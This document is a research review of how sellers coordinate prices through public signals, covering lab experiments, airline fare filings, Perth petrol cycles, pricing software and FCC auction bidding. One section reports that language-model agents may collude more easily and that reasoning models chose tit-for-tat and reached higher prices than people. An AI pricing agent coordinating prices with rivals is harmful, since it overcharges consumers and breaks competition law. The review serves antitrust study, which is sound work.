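Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, put two, four, six or eight sellers in a market where the cheapest seller served every buyer. Costs were zero and buyers would pay up to 100. Each group set prices for 29 periods without communicating, then for 24 periods with a minute of free chat before each decision.

Two sellers reached an average price of 50.4 without chat and 93.5 with it. With chat, the average price rose from 6.0 to 81.3 for four sellers and from 1.1 to 55.2 for eight. Chat therefore raised prices most in the four-seller markets, since pairs already kept prices fairly high without it. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018) conclude in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* that firms have less reason to form an illegal cartel when a market makes tacit collusion easy. An authority that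 searches only for secret conversations may therefore find few in the markets where tacit collusion works best.

These results fit the trigger condition poorly. In this market, n sellers need a discount factor of at least (n − 1)/n to sustain a high price, which is 0.75 for four sellers and 0.875 for eight. After 20 guaranteed periods in each phase, the game continued with probability 5/6, or about 0.83. If that probability serves as the discount factor, four sellers who did not talk could have sustained a price of 100, but they charged 6. Eight sellers who talked charged 55, although under the condition they should have competed. These people seem to have found it harder to agree on a price and trust each other to keep it than to be patient enough.

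Fonseca and Normann also reversed the order for some four-seller groups, which shows what can happen when an authority closes a channel that sellers have already used. Prices in these groups averaged 89.0 while sellers could chat and 67.0 after the experimenters switched chat off, compared with 6.0 in four-seller groups that had not yet talked. Groups that stayed silent in both phases never averaged more than about 6, so practice alone does not explain the difference, and sellers clearly retained what they had learned from the messages. But there were only six groups of each kind, and prices were drifting down during the later silence, so the effect might have worn off eventually.

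### Announcements compared directly with conversation

Harrington and colleagues tested posted prices, announcements and free chat in the same market. In their experiment, 242 students sold identical products to 150 simulated buyers for at least 40 periods. The competitive price was 54 to 55 and the monopoly price was 102. Each seller chose a price and a maximum quantity to sell, so two sellers could charge the same price but split the customers unequally.

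In the silent condition, sellers saw only past prices, quantities and profits. In the announcement condition, each could first send the others one number, the price it said it would charge. In the chat condition, they could write freely to each other for 60 seconds. Some pairs had identical costs. In others, both sellers had the same total capacity, but one could produce 18 units cheaply and the other only 6.

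These results are easier to compare with those of Fonseca and Normann when both are on the price index. The figures for Harrington and colleagues cover periods 21 to 40, when sellers had had time to learn.

| Experiment and sellers | Posted prices only | With announcements | With chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, two with equal costs | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Same experiment, two with unequal costs | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.95 |
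| Same experiment, three with equal costs | 0.03 | 0.06 | Not run |
| Same experiment, four with equal costs | Not run | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| Fonseca and Normann, two | 0.50 | Not run | 0.94 |
| Same experiment, four | 0.06 | Not run | 0.81 |
| Same experiment, six | 0.03 | Not run | 0.65 |
| Same experiment, eight | 0.01 | Not run | 0.55 |

For two sellers with equal costs, announcements raised prices by about a third as much as chat did. Five of the 12 pairs settled on high, identical prices, while another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. Because of this split and the small sample, the increase in average price could be due to chance. However, pairs charged identical high prices in 45% of periods with announcements, compared with 18% without communication and over 90% with chat.

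Announcements raised the prices of unequal pairs by about a fifth as much as chat did, and the increase was statistically clearer than for equal pairs. Yet the two sellers charged the same high price in only about 15% of periods, and none of the pairs achieved high and stable profits. The sellers seem to have kept trying to raise prices together without succeeding.

Harrington and colleagues suggest that unequal sellers had trouble because an equal split was no longer the obvious choice. If they wanted to charge 102 and give the higher-cost seller 60% of the 48 units that buyers would take, the other seller would have to stop at 19 units, but sellers could not propose a quantity through a price announcement. Sellers who could chat found several solutions. One pair took turns, with one seller charging 102 while the other stayed out of the market. Another pair settled on prices of 90 and 82,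 and the lower-priced seller limited its sales so that the other still had some customers.

Announcements barely helped groups of three or four sellers raise prices. A seller who announces a high price has to convince only one rival in a two-seller market, but with three sellers, the second may believe the first and still doubt that the third does, in which case raising its own price would be a mistake. Even if four sellers who couldn't communicate would have charged no more than the competitive price, announcements raised prices by at most about 11% as much as chat did.

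Cason and Davis's three sellers did better, perhaps because they could revise their quotes for two minutes and their final quotes were binding. Real airlines may also have coordinated through announcements, although their cost differences are far larger than an advantage of 12 low-cost units. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their results and actual markets. Firms with years of shared history can probably send stronger signals than students exchanging a single number.

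### People who choose a rule, with or without a chatbot

Sellers in the earlier experiments chose every price themselves. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants instead set up simple pricing software that competed with another participant's for 50 periods. They chose a starting price from 2 to 10 and two rules, one for when their price was the lower one and one for when it was not. A rule could match the rival's price, undercut it or ignore it. The two programs took turns changing their prices, and the seller with the lower price made the sale. There were five such contests, and participants could change their software only between them.

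The sellers could not message each other. The researchers varied the software's design by adding features that commercial pricing tools offer. Some participants read a warning about price wars, some could ask a language-model chatbot for advice, and others could choose from ready-made rules.

Most of these changes raised prices. Average prices were highest when the software offered a tit-for-tat rule, which copies a rival's last move. Chatbot advice did not raise prices any further. Participants chose higher starting prices and more cooperative rules, and prices then stayed fairly steady. A ready-made rule specifies how to respond to a price cut, which Cooper and Kühn's players had to work out in conversation. A software supplier could therefore partly replace a private channel without passing messages between sellers.

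### Why agents may differ from people

When human sellers have only posted prices to go on, two sellers collude to some extent, but four or more collude hardly at all. Several of the obstacles behind this pattern may be smaller for language-model agents.

Sellers that all use the same model are likely to interpret the same price history in similar ways. This could reduce the doubt that kept groups of three from colluding, because if one copy treats a price increase as an invitation to raise prices, its rivals probably do too. Sharing a model could also help sellers with unequal costs settle on the same division of customers. The agents would not need to know that they share a model, since similar reasoning could lead them to similar prices.

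Agents differ from the students more in how many rounds they can play than in how quickly they can respond. A student had perhaps 40 or 50 chances to find a high price, whereas software that reprices every few minutes gets that many in a day. The students also saw every price and could respond in the next period, so reacting every round cannot by itself make agents more collusive than the students were. This limits the argument, reported by Dorner, that algorithms could punish a price cut so quickly that undercutting becomes unprofitable.

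Other differences could make agents collude less. Shame and trust helped Cooper and Kühn's participants keep agreements, and software may not respond to either. In the only direct comparison in this section, Hillenbrand and colleagues had language models choose rules in the same game as their human participants. Models that reason at length before answering often chose tit-for-tat and reached substantially higher prices than people, while models without that ability more often chose to undercut and ended up with low prices.

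## How firms and pricing software have signalled in real markets

Economists who study real companies cannot turn a communication channel on and off as laboratory experimenters can, so they look for times when a public signal appeared. They check whether prices or output changed, then try to rule out other causes.

### Airlines and "capacity discipline"

In the 2000s and 2010s, executives of US airlines often told investors that they were practising "capacity discipline", which meant limiting the seats on sale even when demand was adequate. Passengers who sued four large airlines in 2015 alleged that these remarks were signals to competitors. The US government had already accused airlines in 1992 of colluding through a shared fare database.

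Aryal and colleagues collected 520 transcripts of earnings calls held by 11 airlines between 2002 and 2016. They looked for the phrase "capacity discipline" and for remarks with the same meaning. Software flagged 248 transcripts in which "capacity" appeared with "demand" or "GDP", and one of these counted only if all three researchers agreed. In a 2008 call, for example, Alaska Airlines executives said that every airline needed to cut capacity because of fuel prices. They said Alaska would make some cuts, "see what happens competitively", and reverse them if it lost ground. This is much like price leadership, except that the leader announces that it will back out if nobody follows.

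The older network airlines, such as American, Delta and United, talked about capacity discipline in 41% of their calls. Low-cost airlines seldom did, so Aryal and colleagues focused on the older ones. For each route and month, they checked whether at least two older airlines flew the route and whether all of those airlines had talked about capacity discipline in their latest calls. Their statistical model accounts for each airline's usual number of seats on each route and for its overall growth or shrinkage in each quarter. The estimate therefore comes from differences between routes. If Delta shares one route with an airline that also talked about capacity discipline and another with an airline that did not, the estimate reflects whether Delta offers fewer seats on the first.

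When all the older airlines on a route had talked, airlines offered 2.02% fewer seats there. For an older airline on an average route, that is about 240 seats a month, or one or two flights. Average fares were about 0.6% higher, but that estimate is only borderline significant.

Executives may just have been telling investors the truth about their plans. If so, an airline that discussed its plans should have cut seats regardless of what its rivals said, and even in markets where it had no rivals. Aryal and colleagues tested this by comparing cases in which different airlines had spoken.

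| Who had talked about capacity discipline | Seats offered |
|---|---|
| All the older airlines on the route | 2.0% fewer |
| Only the airline whose seats are being counted | 1.7% more |
| All but one of the older airlines on the route | No clear change |
| Every older airline on the route except the one whose seats are being counted | No clear change |
| An airline with the route to itself | No clear change among such routes; 2.6% more in the full sample |

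An airline that had stayed silent did not cut seats even when all its older rivals on the route had talked, although it had access to the same bad news. This suggests that the cuts were not just the result of airlines learning from each other's remarks that demand was weak and then acting independently.

These results make honest reporting an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out fuel costs. When fuel is expensive, many airlines may talk about capacity at once and make their deepest cuts on routes where competition has already reduced their profits. The result also depends on how a route is defined. It holds for pairs of airports but disappears when Aryal and colleagues treat all airports in a city as one, unless they exclude Washington and New York. In a further check, the following month's talk should have been unrelated to the current month's seats, but it was associated with 0.7%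 more seats. Aryal and colleagues consider this result reassuring, although a statistically significant coefficient in such a test normally counts against a model. They also caution against treating their estimates as proof of collusion.

### How BP taught Perth a weekly pattern

In Perth, Western Australia, petrol companies seem to have coordinated without using words. Since 2001, a state programme called Fuelwatch has required stations to file the next day's price by 2 pm. The government publishes all the prices online at 2:30 pm, and each station must charge its filed price for 24 hours from 6 am the next day. The programme is meant to help drivers find cheap petrol, but only 10% to 15% of shoppers use the website on a given day. Petrol companies can also use it to see all their rivals' prices.

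In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) analysed 1.6 million of these prices, from 2001 to the start of 2015. Perth's prices moved in cycles, with a sudden rise of about 11 cents a litre followed by small daily cuts. Before 2009, the rises could come on any day of the week, and cycles varied widely in length. BP, the largest retailer, with 22% of stations, then spent three years establishing a fixed pattern.

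| Period | What BP did | What its main rivals did |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | Raised prices at all its stations on Wednesdays | Raised theirs on Thursdays |
| August to November 2009 | Kept to Wednesdays, and so charged 10–15% more than rivals for two days a week | Caltex switched to Fridays and the others followed |
| December 2009 to February 2010 | Stopped leading and switched to Fridays | The cycle became unstable |
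| One week in early 2010 | Skipped Wednesday and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday | Caltex, Coles and Woolworths all chose Thursday the following week |
| About ten weeks later | After leading on Wednesdays again with some of its stations, skipped one Wednesday | Caltex raised prices on Thursday, but Coles and Woolworths waited until Friday |
| 2011 to mid-2012 | Led with fewer and fewer stations, and skipped more Wednesdays | Coles and Woolworths now raised prices on Thursdays even in weeks when BP had not led |
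| From August 2012 | Stopped leading on Wednesdays | Continued to raise prices on Thursdays |

The Fuelwatch timetable kept the cost of leading a price increase low. BP's price for Wednesday was online by Tuesday afternoon, and rivals had until 2 pm on Wednesday to file the same price for Thursday, so BP was alone at the high price for only one day. BP reduced the cost further by raising prices at only some of its stations on Wednesdays, 12 to 16 of them in January 2011. It later rotated the increases among stations across the city, which kept any one station from becoming known as expensive. In at least 90% of weeks, each major rival's typical Thursday price exactly matched the price BP's leading stations had charged on Wednesday.

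BP also introduced daily cuts of exactly 2 cents, and by January 2012 most of the four largest companies' stations were making cuts of that size. Because the cuts were fixed, the price at the top of the cycle determined the price on every other day. BP could therefore raise margins for the whole week by raising its Wednesday price. Its Wednesday margin grew from 14.2 to 17 cents between March 2010 and July 2012.

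The average retail margin in Perth doubled, from 4.9 cents a litre before March 2010 to 10.0 cents afterwards. Margins also rose elsewhere in Australia, so BP's signals cannot account for the whole increase. Compared with other cities, Perth's margin rose by 1.0 to 3.5 cents, or 19% to 64%, depending on which years Byrne and de Roos included.

The period after BP stopped sending its signal in August 2012 is the most informative for a regulator. Thursday prices became more scattered, but 91% of the major companies' prices were still within 2 cents of the median. A station that was 2 cents too high on Thursday tended to cut its price by 4 cents on Friday, which brought it back into line. Thursday margins kept growing at much the same rate, from about 16 cents to 19 cents by January 2015. The companies had learned the pattern and no longer needed a leader, much as some laboratory groups kept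 prices high after the experimenters switched off their chat. A ban on BP's Wednesday rises in 2013 would have come too late, because BP had already stopped making them.

Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that managers also talked by telephone. But companies that had agreed on everything by phone would have had little use for a test that two of them failed, and the rivals adopted the pattern gradually and at different speeds. *Negotiating Coordination* (Byrne, 2026), a newer study of petrol retailing, describes a less orderly process in which firms bargained through prices posted on a platform. They went through three years of experiments and several price wars before settling on a new signalling structure that brought stable profit growth.

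### Software that raises its price and waits

BP's strategy required patience and a large network, but a small seller on Amazon can rent software that does something similar. Programs called repricers automatically change a seller's price when rivals change theirs. A simple repricer might keep the price just below the cheapest competitor's. If two sellers both use this rule, they drive each other's prices down until one reaches its minimum.

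Companies that sell repricers responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly return to a high price to encourage competitors to follow. If no third seller has kept its price low, a rival whose software always stays just below the cheapest competitor will follow automatically, even if it doesn't recognise the increase as an invitation.

Musolff, in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, measured the effects of both practices using data from Amazon's Buy Box, where third-party sellers make heavy use of pricing algorithms, according to *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024). Musolff's event study lined up sellers by the date they changed their pricing method and tracked prices before and after.

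Sellers that started using a repricer cut their own prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, its competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. A 9.67% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would leave a price within 1% of where it started. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different events, but it suggests that resets may so far have mostly undone the price wars that repricers caused.

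Musolff expects a larger effect if resetting spreads. In a model where sellers choose among the existing tools, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. But such cycles were still rare in the data, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller with a repricer. Some sellers may have started resetting because they expected costs or demand to rise, in which case prices might have gone up anyway.

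Other evidence from online retail is mixed. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) report that the link between algorithm use and high prices weakens, and can turn negative, as searching becomes harder for consumers. Sellers on these platforms also compete through advertising, so a study of prices alone captures only part of what their software does.

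### German petrol stations that adopted pricing software

Germany also requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which gives pricing software training data and lets it see rivals' prices. More advanced software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins changed in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, although they had no list of the stations that had bought the software.

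The researchers identified adopters by changes in the stations' behavior, a method two of them summarize in Clark and Ershov (2023). They looked for sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its price in a day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when vendors' marketing suggests the software became widely available.

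Stations that expect higher margins might be more likely to buy the software, which would make it look more effective than it is. To address this, the team predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so. They reasoned that head offices often subsidise new technology for reasons unrelated to conditions at a single station.

On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing, which counts against the idea that margins rose just because the software estimated demand better. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, in which case they rose by almost 40%. Margins are a small part of the pump price, so drivers paid far less than 40% more. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues put the two increases at 9% and 28%, and *Algorithmic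 Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* still cites the 28%.

Where all the stations had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but not more likely to follow a price increase. Clark and Ershov compare this to the punishment strategies in theories of collusion, though a station that was only defending its sales would also match price cuts.

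Pricing software can also raise prices without the threat of punishment. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that online retailers differ widely in how often they can change prices. In their analysis, a slow seller that knows its faster rival's software will respond to any price cut within hours expects a cut to win few customers, so it sets a higher price from the start. Prices end up above the usual competitive level even though neither seller is colluding. This explanation fits the German results less well, because margins there rose only when every station had the software, but differences between the stations' programs could still have contributed.

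Rival stations may also have used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. A shared supplier could raise prices by giving competitors the same pricing rule or by drawing on data from all of them. The programs would then not have needed to learn to collude from public prices. Assad and colleagues could not tell which software any station used, so Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software in use.

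### How widely firms use AI to set prices

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, so Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, used job advertisements instead. They searched US online postings from 2010 to early 2024 for jobs that required AI skills and mentioned "pricing", and found 24,461 among 2.7 million pricing jobs. As a check, they compared their measure with Uber's public statements. Uber began to automate surge pricing around 2012, and its first AI pricing jobs appeared in 2013.

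AI jobs made up 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 and about 3% in 2025, according to the San Francisco Fed's *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy* (2026). AI pricing jobs have spread to more industries than AI jobs in general, including transportation and health care. Large and productive firms were the most likely to advertise them.

These firms also raised their markups faster. A Kansas City Fed bulletin from January 2026 reports that a rise of one percentage point in the AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with 0.3% more cumulative growth in markups. Sales and employment also grew faster. Growing firms may have more money to spend on AI, so these correlations do not show that AI caused the growth. They are also not specific evidence of collusion. Adams and colleagues reproduce the link with a model of a monopolist, which has no rivals to collude with and uses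 AI to learn how much different customers will pay. However, the German stations without local competitors saw no such benefit.

Job advertisements probably understate small firms' use of pricing software, because an Amazon seller who rents a repricer, or a petrol station that uses its brand's system, does not need to hire anyone with AI skills. The advertisements also reveal little about language models. The list of AI skills includes chatbots and natural language processing, but it consists mostly of older machine-learning techniques, and the published totals do not separate them. Companies such as Delta use generative AI for pricing, but this does not show whether the tools set final prices without human approval. The Amazon and German studies concern older software, so their estimates may not apply to language-model agents.

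### Intentions, instructions and the missing comparison

A price history can show that rivals followed a signal, but not why the firm sent it. An executive who promises capacity discipline may be trying to reassure shareholders, influence competitors or both, and the transcript would be the same in each case. BP's skipped Wednesdays look like deliberate tests because BP returned to its old pattern the following week and costs did not predict when the skips would happen. An investigator would need BP's internal documents to establish what it intended.

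Pricing software makes it harder still to infer a seller's intentions from its prices. Clark and Ershov report that, according to developers, most customers let the software run without human intervention. A German petrol station owner might have asked for higher profit, a minimum margin or a quick response to local rivals, and all three could produce the same sequence of prices. The owner may also have accepted the default settings without knowing what they were. A seller using a language model could change its strategy by rewriting one sentence of the model's instructions, and an outsider who saw only the prices might not notice.

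Researchers also cannot observe what prices would have been without the signal, so they estimate them from other routes, other cities or earlier years. The result can depend heavily on which comparison they choose, as the range of 19% to 64% for Perth shows. They cannot easily place their results on the price index either, so a 15% rise in German margins could be a small step above the competitive price or a large part of the way to the monopoly price.

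## What happened when a public channel was closed or opened

When a regulator bans a kind of announcement or orders sellers to publish their prices, economists can make the comparison those studies lack, between prices before and after the change. They can often also compare them with prices in similar markets that the change did not affect. One of the best-documented channel closures involves a fare database that US airlines shared.

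### How airlines negotiated through a fare database

In the late 1980s, almost every US airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large airlines jointly owned. The airlines filed changes at least once every working day, and ATP passed them on to all the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) explains how the airlines used these filings to negotiate with each other.

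An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when sales would start, and a last ticket date, when they would end. Neither date was binding. The airline could also attach up to two footnotes, each identified by a code such as "A" or "32". It could put the same code on fares for several routes to show its rivals that it wanted those fares treated as a package.

An airline proposed an increase by filing higher fares with a first ticket date in the future. It lost no customers, because the new fares were not yet on sale. A rival that agreed filed the same fares and date, while one that wanted something else filed a counterproposal. The airlines could repeat this for weeks, postponing the date each time, until every important competitor had filed the same increase. A Continental employee wrote that the new fares "can be delayed again and again" until all the carriers cooperated.

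Airlines also used the same tools to make threats. In April 1989, American was offering a discount on a few flights a day between its hubs in Dallas and Chicago. Delta, which had many empty seats, offered the discount on all its flights on the route. American matched Delta but added a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed a version limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future. Finally, it filed the same low fares, with the same code and last ticket date, between Dallas and Atlanta, which were both Delta hubs.

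A Delta employee described the Atlanta fares as "obvious retaliation". Delta replaced its discount with one limited to two flights, and American then removed the Atlanta fares before their stated end date. As a result, some travellers paid up to $138 more for a round trip between Dallas and Chicago.

Airlines could easily see each other's fare cuts, but with thousands of routes and constant changes, they had trouble telling a punishment from a new round of cheating. The theory of hidden prices predicts this problem. The footnote codes solved it by linking two routes, so a rival could tell why an airline had cut a fare and how to end the cut.

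The government identified more than fifty such agreements between April 1988 and May 1990. Its economic expert examined 29 of the 400 markets affected by one of them and estimated that passengers in those 29 markets had overpaid by at least $11 million.

Anyone could in principle obtain the filings, but only the airlines could make much use of them. They ran programs that sorted each day's changes by date and code across all routes. Travel agents saw only one route at a time, without the codes. The ticket dates were wrong 54% of the time, so they didn't help passengers plan either. In 28% of cases, a fare was still on sale at least fifteen days after it was supposed to end.

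### The lawsuit and the consent decree

The Justice Department sued ATP and eight airlines in December 1992 under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The first charge was that the exchanges had produced actual agreements on fares. US law treats price-fixing agreements as illegal *per se*, so a court doesn't have to weigh their effects.

In its second, broader charge, the Department argued that the airlines had agreed to run a database that made coordination easier than it needed to be, even when they reached no specific deal on fares. Courts judge such arrangements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The unreliability of the ticket dates was therefore important, because it suggested that passengers would lose very little if the dates disappeared. The Department conceded that some coordination was inevitable in an industry where many routes had few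 airlines and everyone could see the fares.

No court ruled on either charge. United and USAir settled on the day the Department sued, and the other six airlines and ATP settled in March 1994. The second settlement, a ten-year consent decree, became final that August. It banned agreements on fares and restricted each of the signalling devices.

| Device | What airlines had used it for | Rule in the decree | What remained allowed |
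|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket dates | Proposing an increase without losing sales | Complete ban | Raising a fare that customers can buy now |
| Last ticket dates | Proposing an end to a discount | Allowed for sales advertised to the public | Matching another airline's dated sale |
| Footnote codes | Linking fares on different routes | No duplicate or empty footnotes | Footnotes with real conditions |
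| Fares that no sensible customer would buy | Displaying a planned price | Ban on fares meant only to communicate plans | Any fare that customers might consider |
| Early access to changes through ATP | Negotiating before the public could see the fares | ATP could not show changes to airlines before sending them to reservation systems | Studying all public fares |

Airlines could still make general statements about future fares, as long as they gave no effective dates and no amounts or rules for particular routes. The restrictions did not mention capacity, so they would not have stopped the talk of "capacity discipline" that Aryal and colleagues later studied.

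Before signing, American wanted to know which practices would remain safe. Its lawyer described an airline that files higher fares at noon on Friday and puts them on sale that day or the next morning. If its competitors haven't matched the increase by Sunday, the airline withdraws it. In another example, one airline raises fares by 10% and a second raises them by only 5%. Both withdraw their increases, and the following Friday the first airline tries again with 5%, which the second accepts.

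The Department confirmed that the decree allowed all of this, even if it became a regular pattern. It reasoned that customers could buy at the higher fares, so an airline that raised them risked losing sales for at least 24 hours. The Department also allowed an airline to answer a rival's low fare on one of the airline's important routes with a low fare on a route that mattered to the rival. Airlines could still propose increases and punish discounts, but they could no longer propose increases without risking sales or use codes to explain their intentions.

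That is a modest loss, because raising fares first costs an airline little if rivals follow quickly. An airline had to wait only a weekend to see whether rivals would follow, and the airlines already had years of practice in interpreting each other's fares.

### Fares fell, then rose again

*Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller, 2010) compares parts of the airline market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, and airlines sold fewer tickets in the affected markets. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

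Miller also tracked how much airlines' behavior depended on multimarket contact, meaning competition with the same rivals on many routes. Such contact can support collusion because an airline can punish a discount in Chicago by cutting fares in Atlanta. Its importance declined and then recovered, which is consistent with a decree that stopped airlines from labeling these fare cuts as punishment but still allowed them to make the cuts.

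The timing suggests that fear of investigators lowered fares more than the loss of the ticket dates did. Six of the eight airlines were not bound by a decree until August 1994, yet prices fell during the investigation and rose once the restrictions were settled. Perhaps the airlines competed harder while the government was examining every filing, then competed less once they knew what was allowed. They may also have needed time to learn how to coordinate through weekend increases. Under either explanation, a study ending soon after the lawsuit would have greatly overstated the intervention's success.

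At least one airline also seems to have tested the limits of the ban. According to the Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause*, filed in August 2004, American had tightened its advance purchase requirements by four days, but only for travel that began after a future date. The change didn't affect passengers who wanted to travel sooner, so American risked little by going first. When other airlines did not follow, it filed low fares at their hubs, some with the same travel dates. American had also left expensive fares in the system next to cheaper ones with identical conditions.

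The travel dates served the same purpose as the old ticket dates and footnote codes. The Department had foreseen this substitution in 1994, and the decree's ban on "any other information" about planned fares was broad enough to cover it. But enforcement was slow. In a statement published by Breaking Travel News, American dated the change in its fares to 2002, while the Department filed its petition four days before the decree was due to expire. American described the matter as a technical dispute and admitted no wrongdoing. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc* (2004), American paid $3 million and accepted a ban on using travel dates to start or match fare increases.

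### Licence numbers hidden in bids

An auctioneer has more control over what rivals can see than an airline regulator does. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. The bidders are buyers, so collusion keeps prices low and the government loses revenue.

The FCC sold many licences at once in a series of rounds. After each round, it published every bid and the bidder's name, and the auction continued until nobody raised a bid. Two companies could benefit by dividing the licences between them while prices were still low, but they were not allowed to discuss how.

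Some bidders used their bids to signal to each other. In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licences in 493 numbered markets. Bids were often in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so bidders could use the last three digits to indicate a market number at almost no cost.

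USWest and McLeod, for example, were competing for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. McLeod also held the high bid in Waterloo, Iowa, at $287,000. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, using the last three digits to tell McLeod that the bid was retaliation for competing in Rochester. McLeod had to pay $345,000 to get Waterloo back. When McLeod bid for Rochester once more, USWest bid $62,378 for another of McLeod's licences, in Marshalltown. McLeod then gave up Rochester.

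The digits made the message clear, but a company could also send it without them by choosing where and when to bid. If a company that has shown no interest in Waterloo bids there immediately after losing Rochester, its rival can probably guess the reason. Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids for both kinds of threat and found 37 episodes.

| Type of threat | Episodes | Bidder won the contested licence soon afterwards |
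|---|---|---|
| With a market number in the digits | 23 | 12 |
| Without one | 14 | 7 |

Threatening bids worked about half the time, with or without coded digits. The comparison is imperfect because coded bids were easier to find and Cramton and Schwartz excluded some ambiguous cases without codes. Still, it gives little reason to expect that removing the digits would have stopped the threats.

The financial effect is harder to judge. On the licences that companies won after a successful threat, the estimated loss was $12 million to $18 million, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. But bidders are most likely to issue threats where competition is already fierce, and the possibility of a threat may keep rivals away from many other licences. Six of the 153 bidders regularly used these tactics, and they won about 40% of the spectrum by population. On two of the three groups of licences,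 they paid about $3.06 per resident, while other bidders paid $4.41, after adjusting for differences between markets and for one unusually high-paying company. The six may also have been better at finding bargains for other reasons, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to signalling.

One of the six, Mercury, had ended bids with the market numbers of Lubbock and Amarillo, Texas, to warn off a competitor, High Plains. In *Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997), the FCC proposed a fine of $650,000. It then required bidders in its auctions to pick from a list of preset amounts, which made it impossible to code messages in the last digits.

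### What signalling remained in the auctions

Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, compared four large auctions held under different rules. They counted jump bids, which exceed the minimum acceptable bid by more than 5% and can intimidate rivals. They also looked for retaliation in the last two auctions. The table uses their strictest definition of retaliation, which requires that the punished company clearly wanted the licence and that the punisher had no other interest in it.

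| Auction | Preset bids | Bidders' names hidden | Bids at the minimum | Jump bids | Episodes of retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C block, 1995–96 | No | No | 51.3% | 4.3% | Not counted |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Yes | No | 98.9% | 1.0% | Not counted |
| Advanced Wireless Services, 2006 | Yes | No | 98.5% | 1.1% | 38 |
| 700 MHz, 2008 | Yes | Yes | 99.97% | 0.03% | 17 |

Bidders still retaliated when bid amounts were preset. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile had held the high bid for Hawaii for more than sixty rounds when Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile retook Hawaii and bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading, for the only time in the auction. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid on Hawaii again. USWest and McLeod had the same exchange in 1996, except that USWest's bids included a market number.

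The number of retaliation episodes fell by more than half in 2008, when the FCC hid bidders' names until the auction was over, even though companies placed more than twice as many bids. A bidder that does not know who outbid it cannot easily retaliate by bidding on a licence that its rival wants.

Even the 17 remaining episodes may not have been threats. The bidders could not see each other's names, so some of these bids probably looked like retaliation by chance, as would some of the 38 in 2006. Under Bajari and Yeo's loosest definition, the count fell only from 317 to 275, so that definition may mostly pick up coincidences. The auctions also differed in the licences for sale, the companies taking part and the minimum opening bids. Bajari and Yeo therefore treat their results as suggestive. They measured bidding behavior, so their results do not show how much more the government earned.

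Smaller companies such as MetroPCS argued against hiding the names because they needed to know who else was bidding to reassure their lenders about what a licence was worth. To account for this drawback, the FCC had planned in 2006 to hide names only if competition looked weak. The names would stay public if bidders were eligible, in total, for at least three times as much spectrum as was on sale. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public and T-Mobile could see which bidders to punish.

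### Cement letters in Britain

British cement makers used to send their customers general letters announcing a price increase. The increase was the same in every letter, so a rival that saw one knew what the supplier was proposing to the whole market. In 2014, the UK's Competition Commission concluded that the largest producers were coordinating tacitly. Its successor, the Competition and Markets Authority, banned the general letters in 2016. A supplier may still write to a customer about that customer's own price.

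The order makes a proposed increase harder for rivals to read, which addresses one of the two ways such letters can raise prices. But a personal letter with an inflated opening price could still weaken buyers' bargaining if all the suppliers inflate their prices, as in Harrington and Ye's model.

Buyers lose very little under the order, because each still receives notice of the price that applies to it. The benefit is hard to measure because the authority restricted publication of recent market data at about the same time, and the industry's ownership changed after Lafarge and Holcim merged in 2015. Any of these changes could have caused a fall in cement prices after 2016, so a simple comparison of prices before and after the order cannot isolate the effect of the letters.

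### One petrol retailer leaves a price exchange

In Australia, a firm called Informed Sources collected prices from petrol stations and sent them to subscribing retailers almost in real time. The prices were already displayed at the roadside, but the service let a head office follow a whole city at once. The Australian competition authority sued Informed Sources and five large retailers in 2014, arguing that the exchange made it easier to coordinate prices.

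Most of the parties settled by widening access to the channel. Informed Sources agreed to make its data available to consumers as well. Coles agreed to leave the service, but the other retailers could keep using it. This created an unusual experiment in which one large seller lost its detailed view of rivals' prices while the rivals kept theirs.

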